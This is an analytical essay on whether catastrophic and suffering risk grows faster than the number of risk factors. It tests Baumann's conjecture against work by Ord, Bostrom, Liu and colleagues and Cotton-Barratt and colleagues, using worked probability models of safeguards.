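# Does catastrophic risk grow faster than the number of risk factors?

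## What is claimed about risk factors that occur together?

A risk factor is a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or more severe. In medicine, for example, doctors treat high blood pressure because it raises the chance of stroke, heart disease and kidney disease. Disaster planners use the term similarly. A weak government does not cause an earthquake, but it may slow the rescue and so raise the death toll. Since about 2019, a few writers on very large risks have applied the idea to civilisation as a whole, and they have had to ask what happens when several risk factors are present at once.

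In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2019) guessed that risk factors occurring together do more harm than their number would suggest, because a society that works well in other respects can make up for a single one. He made the claim in a few paragraphs at the end of a short post, published on his own website, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to reduce future suffering.

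### The catastrophes in question

A catastrophic risk, broadly defined, is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, possibly enough to threaten civilisation. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the category has no single precise definition. Existential risk is a narrower category. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020) as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). This includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses an older phrase from Althaus and Gloor (2016), who described suffering "in cosmically significant amounts".

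Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, observes that in Baumann's later treatment, s-risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. Extinction would destroy humanity's potential but might involve no astronomical suffering. Conversely, a rich and stable civilisation could create enormous numbers of suffering animals or artificial minds as a by-product of something its citizens value.

### Ord's existential risk factors

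In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he used war between great powers as an example. He guessed that ruling out such a war for the next hundred years would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth. Since he put the total at one in six, the threat of such a war would account for roughly one chance in sixty. That is far more than he attributes to asteroids, even though a great-power war need not itself be an existential catastrophe.

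Ord added that the contributions of different factors do not have to sum to 100 per cent, because they overlap. Suppose that some catastrophe can happen only if there is both a war and a secret weapons programme. Preventing either one removes the whole risk, so each contributes 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent. Ord treated this as a point about how to count contributions. But contributions overlap in this way only where the factors depend on one another, in their causes or in their effects, and Baumann's claim is about that kind of dependence.

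Ord's definition covers only probability, while Baumann's also covers magnitude. This difference suits their subjects, because Ord mostly treats the loss of humanity's potential as something that either happens or does not, whereas suffering comes in degrees. A condition that made an s-risk ten times larger would matter even if it made the s-risk no more likely.

Neither definition fully separates risk factors from catastrophes. In the forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, poppinfresh (2022) defined an existential risk factor as something that affects several other existential risks, but also gave a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of an extinction-level war by 2100. On those figures, great-power conflict is both a risk factor and an existential risk. The direction of an effect can also be uncertain. Poppinfresh argued that tension between great powers probably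 hampers cooperation, but might also speed up defensive technology and lead countries to adopt more varied policies, so that they do not all make the same mistake. The effect was uncertain enough that poppinfresh left this pathway out of the numerical model.

### Baumann's lists

Baumann turned to risk factors because he thought individual stories about how an s-risk might come about were too speculative. His 2019 post has four:

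- Advanced technological capabilities. Without them humanity probably could not produce suffering on an astronomical scale. Space colonisation would multiply the number of sentient beings, and detailed simulations might contain digital minds able to suffer. Baumann is careful to say that technology is not bad in itself: it raises the stakes in both directions.
- Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks. People may not see the danger in time, or competition may push them to skimp on safety, or those with power may know and not care, particularly if the victims are animals or artificial beings.
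- Inadequate security and law enforcement. Some actors want to harm others, and a society may be unable to stop them. Baumann worries about strong defences here as well as strong weapons, since an actor safe behind its own borders has little reason to fear punishment for what it does inside them.
- Polarisation and divergence of values. Factions with little in common may ignore one another's moral concerns, fail to strike cheap compromises or escalate their conflicts. A wide spread of values also makes it likelier that somebody holds very bad ones.

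The four factors overlap. Polarisation is on the list partly because hostile factions would dismiss efforts at prevention, and weak prevention is itself a factor. Escalating conflict appears twice, once as a result of competitive pressure and once as a result of divided values. Splitting "lack of efforts" into its three causes would give six factors instead of four without changing the situation described. A claim about how risk grows with the number of factors therefore depends partly on how one counts them.

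Baumann's own list of risk factors has changed since his 2019 post. His book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), announced in *New book on s-risks*, has a seventh chapter with the same title as the post. The chapter regroups the factors, adds malevolent actors as a separate factor, and draws its comparison from medicine, where the post used disaster prevention. The post had already treated malevolence as a reason to worry about two other factors. Its entry on security assumed that some actors wish to cause harm, and its entry on values mentioned hatred, sadism and vengeance.

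### Two statements of the claim

In 2019 Baumann wrote that he was most worried about worlds in which many risk factors occur together. He guessed that having all four factors would be "more than four times as bad" as having just one, meaning that overall risk "scales super-linearly in individual factors". In 2022 he wrote that risk "might" scale super-linearly, so that two factors would make an s-risk more than twice as likely as one factor would.

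The later sentence is about a different quantity from the earlier one. How bad a world is, in the sense relevant here, depends on both the chance of an s-risk and how much suffering it would involve. Suppose one factor brings a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe of size 100, and four factors bring a 2 per cent chance of one of size 300. Multiplying chance by size gives 1 for the first world and 6 for the second, so the four-factor world is six times as bad but only twice as likely to end in catastrophe. If four factors instead brought a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe of size 50, that world would be five times as likely to end in catastrophe but only two and a half times as bad. Evidence for either statement is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. Likelihood also cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the scale of suffering has no comparable limit.

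Baumann's two statements also cover different numbers of factors, so one could be true without the other. If the chance of an s-risk were 1 per cent with one factor, 1.5 with two, 2 with three and 5 with all four, four factors would be more than four times as dangerous as one, but two would be less than twice as dangerous. If the chances were instead 1, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 per cent, two factors would be more than twice as dangerous as one, but four would be less than four times as dangerous. Both statements would be true if the risk were zero with no factors and rose by a larger amount with each one added. Baumann presumably has something like this in mind, but neither statement alone describes it.

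The claim's significance also depends on which single factor the comparison world contains. Baumann himself says that a society without advanced technology can produce only a limited amount of suffering, and three of his four one-factor worlds lack it. A world with all four factors is almost certain to be more than four times as bad as one that is polarised but technologically modest, so the claim shows little beyond the importance of technology if that is the comparison. It is much more informative if the comparison is with a world that has the technology but none of the other problems.

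The baseline risk is the risk when none of the listed factors is present. Growth is super-linear when the risk with *n* factors is more than *n* times the risk with one. An effect is super-additive when the joint rise above baseline exceeds the sum of the rises that each factor causes alone, and sub-additive when it is less than that sum. For example, if the baseline is 1 per cent and each of two factors alone would raise the risk to 3 per cent, the separate rises add up to 4 points. If both factors together produce a risk of 5.5 per cent, the joint rise is 4.5 points, so the effect is super-additive, but it is not super-linear because 5.5 is less than twice 3. If they produce a risk of 4 per cent, the joint rise is only 3 points and the effect is sub-additive. Baumann's wording describes super-linear growth, which is a more demanding condition than super-additivity, and he does not mention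 the baseline.

Both statements are conjectures, and he appropriately hedges them with "I'd guess" and "might", because he offers no data, no model and no estimate of what any single factor does. The post closes with questions for further research: how to make each factor less likely, how likely it is to arise, and what effect powerful artificial intelligence or other transformative technologies would have on it. All of these questions concern individual factors rather than how the factors interact, the subject he had just raised.

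### The argument behind the claim

What he does offer is a reason. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. When a single risk factor is present, favourable conditions elsewhere in society can reduce its effect, at least to some extent.
2. Each added risk factor removes one of those favourable conditions.
3. Therefore risk rises faster than the number of risk factors.

Compensation is the reduction described in the first step, and a safeguard is a condition, institution or limit that can avert or reduce the harm. Baumann states the first step and the conclusion explicitly and links them with "because". He conveys the middle step only through four brief examples. In one, a fair political compromise protects those who suffer even though few people care about them.

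The argument depends heavily on that middle step, which assumes that the safeguards are the absence of the risk factors. A society protected by the absence of polarisation, for example, loses that protection when polarisation arrives. The assumption is plausible for a list like Baumann's, which mostly covers things a society can do well or badly. But it could fail if something off the list, such as a habit of caution among officials, contains the damage from one factor, since a second factor could then appear without weakening that safeguard. Even if both steps are true, they may not establish growth as fast as the conclusion requires.

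### Objections so far

Hardly anyone has contested the claim in public. In comments on the 2019 forum post, JanBrauner praised the perspective as useful, and EvanWard proposed adding as a risk factor anything, such as genetic engineering, that helps organisms survive and reproduce regardless of how they feel. Neither discussed interactions between risk factors. Comments on the 2022 book announcement were mostly about fictional s-risks and audiobook formats. Rozas criticized other parts of the book, arguing that Baumann's definition of s-risks is too restrictive, that a focus on total suffering has odd implications, and that expected-value reasoning lets tiny probabilities of vast harm dominate every decision. I would not read much into this silence, because a conjecture at the end of a short post is easy to overlook.

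Ord comes closest to a challenge, though he was not discussing Baumann. When Wiblin and colleagues asked whether moderately high warming might leave the world more exposed to pandemics, he thought it quite plausible, but said he found it hard to make a convincing argument from "double catastrophes". If two events each have a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand, unless something links them. One such link is a common cause, a single event or weakness that makes several safeguards fail together. Ord said he could be wrong, since few people had tried to build the case, and he invited others to suggest the scariest-looking combinations.

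His doubt is about how often problems coincide, while Baumann's guess is about how bad things are when they do. Anyone who worries most about worlds with many risk factors needs a view on both. Risk factors are more likely to coincide than rare disasters are, because polarisation or weak law enforcement can last for decades and may be quite common. Suppose each of the four factors had an even chance of being present, independently of the others. Worlds with exactly one factor would then be four times as common as worlds with all four, so the four-factor worlds would contribute more to the total danger only if they were, on average, more than four times as bad.

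## How can the rest of society make up for one risk factor?

The case for worrying about combinations of risk factors depends on the rest of society being able to compensate for a single one. Baumann illustrates this with four short examples. They work in quite different ways, and each requires conditions that he mostly leaves unstated.

### Fair compromise

The first example is a society with advanced technology and healthy politics, where few people care about preventing suffering but the government tries to take everyone's concerns into account. Baumann thinks that even low levels of concern "could go a long way" there. The few who care could get what they badly want through a trade, since the majority does not much mind granting it if it has to give up little. For instance, the majority might accept a safety standard for simulations that could contain sentient minds, and then carry on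 with its projects.

The amount of resources a precaution requires matters a great deal. Suppose that 5 per cent of a society cares about the problem and that a precaution would use 1 per cent of the society's resources. If the winner takes all, the other 95 per cent can ignore the precaution. If each group controls resources in proportion to its size, the minority has five times the resources required. But if the precaution would use 20 per cent of the society's resources, the minority has only a quarter of what is required.

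Baumann expects cheap precautions to exist because he thinks s-risks are probably avoidable and better technology may make it easier to avoid incidental suffering, meaning suffering that is a by-product of some other aim. He compares this to better methods of stunning animals before slaughter. The comparison is good, but it also shows the limits of cheap precautions. Stunning spares an animal pain at the end of its life but doesn't improve how it lived until then, which would usually cost much more to change.

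Animals and digital minds cannot bargain, so even a perfectly fair compromise protects them only if somebody with a say in it cares about them. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people with diverse views share a wish to stay well away from the very worst outcomes. The coalition for the precaution could therefore be much larger than 5 per cent, at least for outcomes that nearly everyone finds horrifying. This helps less if most people do not regard the victims as beings who can suffer.

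### Limited technology

In the second example, society is polarised, poorly policed and uninterested in prevention, but it lacks the technology to produce suffering on an astronomical scale. A cruel ruler confined to one planet can harm only those who live on it, even if nobody is wise or kind.

Limited technology can make up for the other risk factors only if the limit lasts. Baumann writes in a footnote that what matters for s-risks is what happens once civilisation reaches technological maturity, if it ever does, because any possible technology exists by then. On this view, a society with limited technology has usually just not acquired the rest yet. The limit would be permanent only if progress stopped for good, or if space colonisation and digital minds turned out to be impossible. Otherwise it only delays the risk, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone uses the time to fix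 the other three problems.

### Enforcement of basic rules

In the third example, a society has polarised values and makes inadequate efforts at prevention, but it still enforces a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others or threatening to do so. Factions that disagree about almost everything can agree on such a ban because each wants protection from the others. The ban prevents some of the worst acts even if nobody's values change.

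This works only if enforcers can detect violations and reach the violators, and if "others" includes the potential victims. A law that protects only citizens does not help a simulated mind whose owner torments it in private. The rule also does not cover incidental suffering, such as when a company creates a billion suffering minds as a by-product of its business without intending to harm anyone.

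Enforcement must be more reliable when one offender can do more damage. Suppose the police stop 99 per cent of attempts at some crime. If there are a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. A society can tolerate that risk for burglary, but not for a crime where one success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Committed and influential people

In Baumann's last and least specific example, many influential and thoughtful people work to avert s-risks. He expects that they would probably find a way to prevent the worst, even in otherwise difficult circumstances. This is plausible partly because such people can choose their method once they understand the problem. But a solution has to exist, and they have to be able to carry it out in time. Baumann says that some s-risks may require a lot of foresight, because it would be too late to prevent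 them once the suffering began.

The history of nuclear weapons, much of it recounted in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is a useful test of whether the rest of society can make up for one risk factor. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, quickly saw the danger and urged fellow physicists not to publish on it. He later enlisted Albert Einstein, and they wrote to President Roosevelt, whose government responded by building the bomb. Szilard then argued, without success, for demonstrating it over an unpopulated area. After the war many of the scientists favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they no longer had a say in nuclear policy. These scientists were thoughtful and had unusually good access to power, but they had little influence over how governments used the discovery.

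Bostrom points out that disarmament efforts during the Cold War achieved only limited reductions. A shortage of time or of committed people seems unlikely to explain this, since the Cold War lasted for decades and both sides accepted that the threat was real. Bostrom blames the lack of any global institution able to enforce a treaty. If he is right, committed people may need good institutions to succeed, and so may be unable to make up for bad ones.

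### How much the examples claim

| Favourable condition | Risk factors present | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fair compromise | Advanced technology, lack of efforts | Lowers the chance of harm, and may reduce its size |
| Limited technology | Lack of efforts, inadequate security, polarisation | Caps the size of the harm |
| Enforcement of basic rules | Lack of efforts, polarisation, possibly advanced technology | Lowers the chance of deliberate harm |
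| Committed and influential people | Up to three: advanced technology, inadequate security, polarisation | Lowers the chance of harm |

Baumann offers these examples as reasons to think that society can compensate for a single risk factor, but none of them is limited to a single factor. In the second, one favourable condition compensates for three problems at once, which is a stronger and more doubtful claim than the one he set out to support. It is easier to believe that a well-run society could cope with polarisation than that a few enforced rules would be enough in a society that is bitterly divided, does little about prevention and has the technology to create suffering on a vast scale. Baumann only says that such rules would "plausibly help", which may be all he needs.

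The last column of the table also matters because a safeguard that lowers the chance of harm can fail if people try to get past it often enough, as in the example with a hundred attempts. A cap on the size of the harm still holds after the first failure, but it doesn't make small harms rarer.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three similar layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe. This scheme does not apply neatly to s-risks, because the survivors may be the ones suffering. The nearest equivalent of resilience would be the ability to end the suffering once it had begun, for example by shutting down the simulations responsible. None of the four examples clearly includes this ability.

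### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers have a more general way of describing how one good condition can offset a bad one. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply it to existential risk and write the risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. A major earthquake, for example, is a hazard that endangers a city only if the city's buildings or institutions could give way in one that strong (vulnerability) and the city lies in an earthquake zone (exposure). Because the formula multiplies the three factors, the risk is zero if any of them is zero, and halving all three would cut it to an eighth. Liu and colleagues do not propose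 units or measure anything, so the formula is best read as a claim that harm needs all three.

A society that cannot remove a hazard can therefore still protect itself by reducing its vulnerability or exposure. Baumann's factors fit this scheme only loosely. Advanced technology creates hazards, but it could also increase exposure, because space colonisation would multiply the number of beings who could suffer. Polarisation adds to the hazard by producing hostile factions and to vulnerability by making cooperation harder. Removing one of his factors therefore need not bring any term in the product to zero. For example, a united society may still contain a few people who want to do harm.

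Liu and colleagues also make an exception for overwhelming hazards. If a physics experiment made this part of the universe uninhabitable, strong institutions would be of no use afterwards. At the other extreme, they argue that small shocks can bring down a society that is fragile enough. Compensation should therefore matter most for hazards between these extremes.

A society may also be able to compensate for a risk factor but choose not to. Some vulnerabilities come from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, and some from negligence, such as security flaws in computer chips used worldwide. But Liu and colleagues point out that people maintain others on purpose, because they want something else more than safety. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government gave people incentives to return to New Orleans and spent billions rebuilding it, knowing the city would remain unsafe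 even with better defences.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument about how technology combines with weak governance comes from the same paper by Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

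His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes them.
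- There is no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

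The word "unless" makes this a claim about compensation. In Bostrom's main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. With exactly the same people and police, ordinary policing would be adequate in the real world but not in the imagined one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 potential bombers.

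Different dangers call for different institutions. If individuals can easily cause mass destruction, Bostrom thinks that states need extremely effective preventive policing, able to intercept people before they act. If states gain by striking first, the remedy is global governance, and better domestic surveillance might make things worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. If millions of people each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gas emissions, states have to agree on rules but can usually enforce them after the fact. Some dangers, such as a pathogen that could kill billions in a single release, require both policing and global governance, because every state would have to police its own territory and reluctant states would have to be compelled to do so.

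Neither remedy would help with a technology that has a hidden fatal flaw. Even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it, because they would wrongly believe that its benefits outweighed its harms.

Some other safeguards look surprisingly weak. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilisation, might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many of these people it would take to devastate civilisation, and he treats each tenfold range of possible numbers as about equally likely. Halving the group spans only about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so if the possible numbers span five such ranges, the risk falls by about 6 per cent.

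More altruism has a similar problem when everyone acts separately. Suppose half the population would do something harmful to save 1 per cent of their annual income, and this would be enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom notes that if people became altruistic enough to refuse unless it saved them at least 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. In Baumann's first example, weak concern achieves much more because an institution turns it into a policy that applies to everyone.

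*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The first objection applies only to dangers that require malice, whereas a first strike or runaway emissions could result from fear or ordinary self-interest. The second fairly challenges the hypothesis's practical importance but not its truth, because the hypothesis explicitly assumes continued development. Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

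The hypothesis is about devastation rather than s-risks, but Baumann thinks large parts of the analysis also apply to preventing s-risks. These parts seem to include the central point that institutions good enough for today's technology may not be good enough for future technology.

### Safeguards that create new risks

Liu and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce vulnerability can create new risks. They call this iatrogenesis, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Several of the safeguards above are open to this objection.

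Preventive policing is the most obvious case. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene when necessary. He acknowledges that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. A bad regime that captured a world government might also never allow anyone to try an alternative. Building the surveillance system and keeping it in reserve carries a similar danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". This should especially worry anyone concerned with s-risks, because a permanent tyranny with advanced technology could keep inflicting suffering with nobody left to stop it.

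Bostrom has several replies. The system could require the consent of several independent parties before it operated, and could release only the information needed for a particular decision. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise, the protection might be worth that risk. He says he has not settled whether it would be, which some of his critics have missed. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay critical of his proposals, rightly pointed out that he discusses the downsides and makes the strength of his case depend on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

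A rough calculation shows why that probability matters. Suppose a technology brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe through misuse, and strict policing cuts this to 2 per cent but adds a 3 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad and never occur together, the total risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent. If the chance of misuse was only 4 per cent and policing cuts it by the same proportion, the total falls only to 3.8 per cent. If tyranny is three times as bad as the other catastrophe, policing makes the first case slightly worse overall, because the weighted total rises from 10 to 11 (2 plus three times 3) even though the chance of either outcome has halved.

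In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds a possible vicious circle. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, so surveillance that drifts towards it would enlarge the group it was meant to control. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The example illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how large the effect is. Ćirković would rather deradicalise potential attackers and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. Bostrom's estimate suggests that deradicalisation alone would not reduce the risk much. Ćirković accepts that it would not eliminate the group, but thinks it would gain time. He admits that a comprehensive map is still far off.

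Strong defence can free an actor from the fear of punishment, even though it seems to remedy inadequate security. Baumann suspects strong defence may be a bigger concern for s-risks than strong offence. He imagines a civilisation spread across several galaxies, whose powers are so far apart that they can hardly attack one another.

One reply is that some kinds of defence strengthen deterrence. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers were confident they could retaliate after an attack. Submarines protected their missiles, but their cities remained exposed. However, deterrence requires some risk that the weapons will be used. Liu and colleagues quote Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons would not deter anybody if the probability of their going off were zero. Deterrence would also not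 keep a power from mistreating its own subjects unless outsiders cared enough about them to threaten it.

Compassion could also backfire. More of it should reduce incidental suffering, but Baumann says in a footnote that its effect on agential s-risks, in which someone causes suffering deliberately, is unclear because it may also increase them. He does not explain how. The most likely mechanism is blackmail, since threatening to create suffering works only on people who mind. His third example partly addresses this, because its basic rules prohibit threats as well as harm. He also mentions surrogate goals, which would give an AI system something harmless to care about so that blackmailers would threaten that instead. If blackmail is the mechanism, spreading compassion without also improving enforcement would be risky.

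Finally, limited technology also has drawbacks. As the stunning example suggests, better technology can make suffering cheaper to avoid. It is also the only protection against some natural dangers. Bostrom gives the example of a meteor barrage, which a civilisation could survive only if it could deflect meteors. He thinks technological dangers are probably greater than natural ones, but is less sure of this for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

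His answer is to change the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Dangerous and protective technologies are harder to tell apart for s-risks, because the technology for settling other planets or running detailed simulations is much the same whether the resulting lives are good or terrible.

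## Does compensation mean that risk grows faster than the number of factors?

Even if a society can compensate for one risk factor, four factors aren't necessarily more than four times as bad as one. That depends on how much each safeguard reduces the risk, how the factors combine, and which worlds one compares.

### Two tests

We can test for super-linear growth using two statements by Baumann. The test from his 2019 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk blog is whether four factors are more than four times as bad as one. The test from his 2022 book is whether two factors make an s-risk more than twice as likely as one does. The easiest case to start with is one where every catastrophe is equally bad, because both tests are then about probability.

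Super-additivity is a different test, which epidemiologists use for pairs of exposures. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write it as a formula. Let R₀₀ be the baseline risk, R₁₀ and R₀₁ the risks with only one of the two factors, and R₁₁ the risk with both. The effect is super-additive if

R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀ > 0

The baseline has a plus sign because each single-factor risk already includes it, so subtracting both of them takes it away twice.

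These tests can give different results. Suppose the baseline risk is 1 per cent and each factor adds 2 percentage points, regardless of which others are present. The risk is then 3 per cent with one factor, 5 with two, 7 with three and 9 with four. The factors do not interact. The risk with four factors is three times the risk with one, which fails the 2019 test.

For factors of equal strength, growth is super-linear if Rₙ − nR₁ is positive, where Rₙ is the risk with *n* factors. The effect is super-additive if (Rₙ − R₀) − n(R₁ − R₀) is positive, where R₀ is the baseline. This simplifies to Rₙ − nR₁ + (n − 1)R₀, which is larger than the first expression by (n − 1) times the baseline. Super-linear growth therefore implies a super-additive effect, but an effect can be super-additive without super-linear growth. With four factors, this happens when the risk falls short of the 2019 test for super-linear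 growth by less than three times the baseline.

If the baseline risk is zero, the tests are the same. Baumann's four factors give a baseline close to zero, because a world with none of them has no advanced technology and so can hardly produce suffering on an astronomical scale. But for anyone who takes advanced technology for granted, the baseline is the risk in a technological society that works well in other respects, which may not be small.

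### A model of safeguards

Baumann gave no formula. The simplest one that fits his reasoning starts from the worst world, in which all four factors are present and the chance of catastrophe is P₄. Each factor that is absent leaves one safeguard in place, and each safeguard averts the catastrophe with probability *a*, independently of the others. With *k* factors present there are 4 − k safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail:

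Rₖ = P₄ × (1 − a)^(4 − k)

Suppose P₄ is 40 per cent and each safeguard works 30 per cent of the time. A world with one factor has three safeguards, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 13.7 per cent. Together the safeguards compensate a lot, averting about two thirds of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, but four factors are still only 2.9 times as dangerous as one, so the 2019 test fails. If each safeguard works half the time, one factor gives a risk of 5 per cent and four factors are eight times as dangerous.

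| | a = 0.3 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no factors | 9.6% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Risk with one | 13.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Risk with two | 19.6% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Risk with three | 28.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Risk with four | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Four factors relative to one | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| Two factors relative to one | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

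Four factors are 1/(1 − *a*)³ times as dangerous as one, which is more than four if *a* is above about 0.37. Two factors are 1/(1 − *a*) times as dangerous as one, which is more than two only if *a* is above 0.5. P₄ cancels out of both ratios, so the thresholds don't depend on how dangerous the worst world is.

In this model, Baumann's 2022 statement is harder to satisfy than his 2019 one, even though it is about only two factors. Going from one factor to four removes three safeguards, and their effects compound, whereas going from one to two removes only one. If *a* is between 0.37 and 0.5, only the 2019 statement is true.

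The effect is super-additive for any *a* above zero. Take any two factors and hold the rest of the world fixed. If the risk with both is X, then it is X(1 − a) with either one and X(1 − a)² with neither, so the test for super-additivity gives

X − 2X(1 − a) + X(1 − a)² = Xa²

This is positive whenever the safeguards have any effect. In the first column of the table, for example, successive factors add about 4, 6, 8 and 12 percentage points.

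I'd be careful about how much this proves, because the model multiplies probabilities, which more or less guarantees the result. VanderWeele and Knol explain that if two exposures both affect an outcome and their effects on risk multiply exactly, there must be an interaction on the additive scale. If both exposures raise the risk, that interaction is positive. They therefore consider it uninteresting merely to find an interaction on some scale. Someone who accepts Baumann's premises and the independence of the safeguards has already accepted a super-additive effect, but the size of *a* remains open.

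Nobody seems to have estimated *a*, and it probably varies widely. A police force that stops nine crimes in ten has an *a* of 0.9 for those crimes. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut one kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, which implies an *a* of 0.05 to 0.1. With four safeguards this weak, the worst world would be at most about 1.4 times as dangerous as a world with one factor.

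There may also be some dangers that no safeguard on the list can prevent. If these add 10 percentage points to the risk in every world and *a* is 0.5, the risk is 15 per cent with one factor and 50 per cent with four. The ratio falls from 8 to 3.3 and the 2019 test fails, although the safeguards work as well as before. Adding anything over about 6.7 points would make it fail. The super-additive effect doesn't change, because a constant added to all four terms cancels out.

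### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a similar formula for their three layers of protection against human extinction. They write the probability that a given danger causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of them halves the risk.

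This formula is better justified than the safeguard model. It is true by definition, whether or not the layers are independent, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the previous layer having failed. Independence matters only if one assumes that weakening one layer leaves the others unchanged.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe risk factors as events or conditions that may weaken these layers even if they pose no immediate risk of extinction themselves. Suppose each layer fails 10 per cent of the time in a well-run society, and each of three risk factors raises the failure rate of a different layer to 50 per cent. The risk of extinction from this danger is then 0.1 per cent with no factors, 0.5 per cent with one, 2.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three, so the risk with three factors is 25 times the risk with one. In the safeguard model, *a* is 0.8, because keeping a layer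 strong prevents four out of five of the failures that would otherwise happen.

That example depends on each factor weakening a different layer. But as the paper notes, a regional war could hinder global cooperation and so impede many defences at once. If a single factor raised all three failure rates to 50 per cent, it would bring the risk to 12.5 per cent by itself. Further factors could then multiply the risk by at most eight, because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

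Some layers also provide little protection to begin with. In the paper's example, a large asteroid that caused a catastrophe would very probably cause a global one. Since *g* is already close to 1, a factor that weakened the response would add almost nothing to the risk. The same factor could greatly increase the risk from an epidemic, where an early response may stop the disease from spreading.

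Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not consider interactions between the layers, which could raise or lower the risk. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, might slow research on a treatment, but might also make a malicious attack harder.

Applying the formula to several dangers at once creates another kind of dependence. Suppose there are two mutually exclusive dangers. The severe one has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and nothing can prevent or contain it. The milder one has a 9 per cent chance of occurring without good prevention, which always stops it, and a good response contains it nine times out of ten. With good prevention, *c* is 1 per cent and *g* is 100 per cent, so the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 per cent. Without good prevention but with a good response, *c* is 10 per cent and *g* is 19 per cent, so the chance is 1.9 per cent. Catastrophes become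 ten times as likely, but global catastrophes become less than twice as likely, because the additional catastrophes are milder and usually contained.

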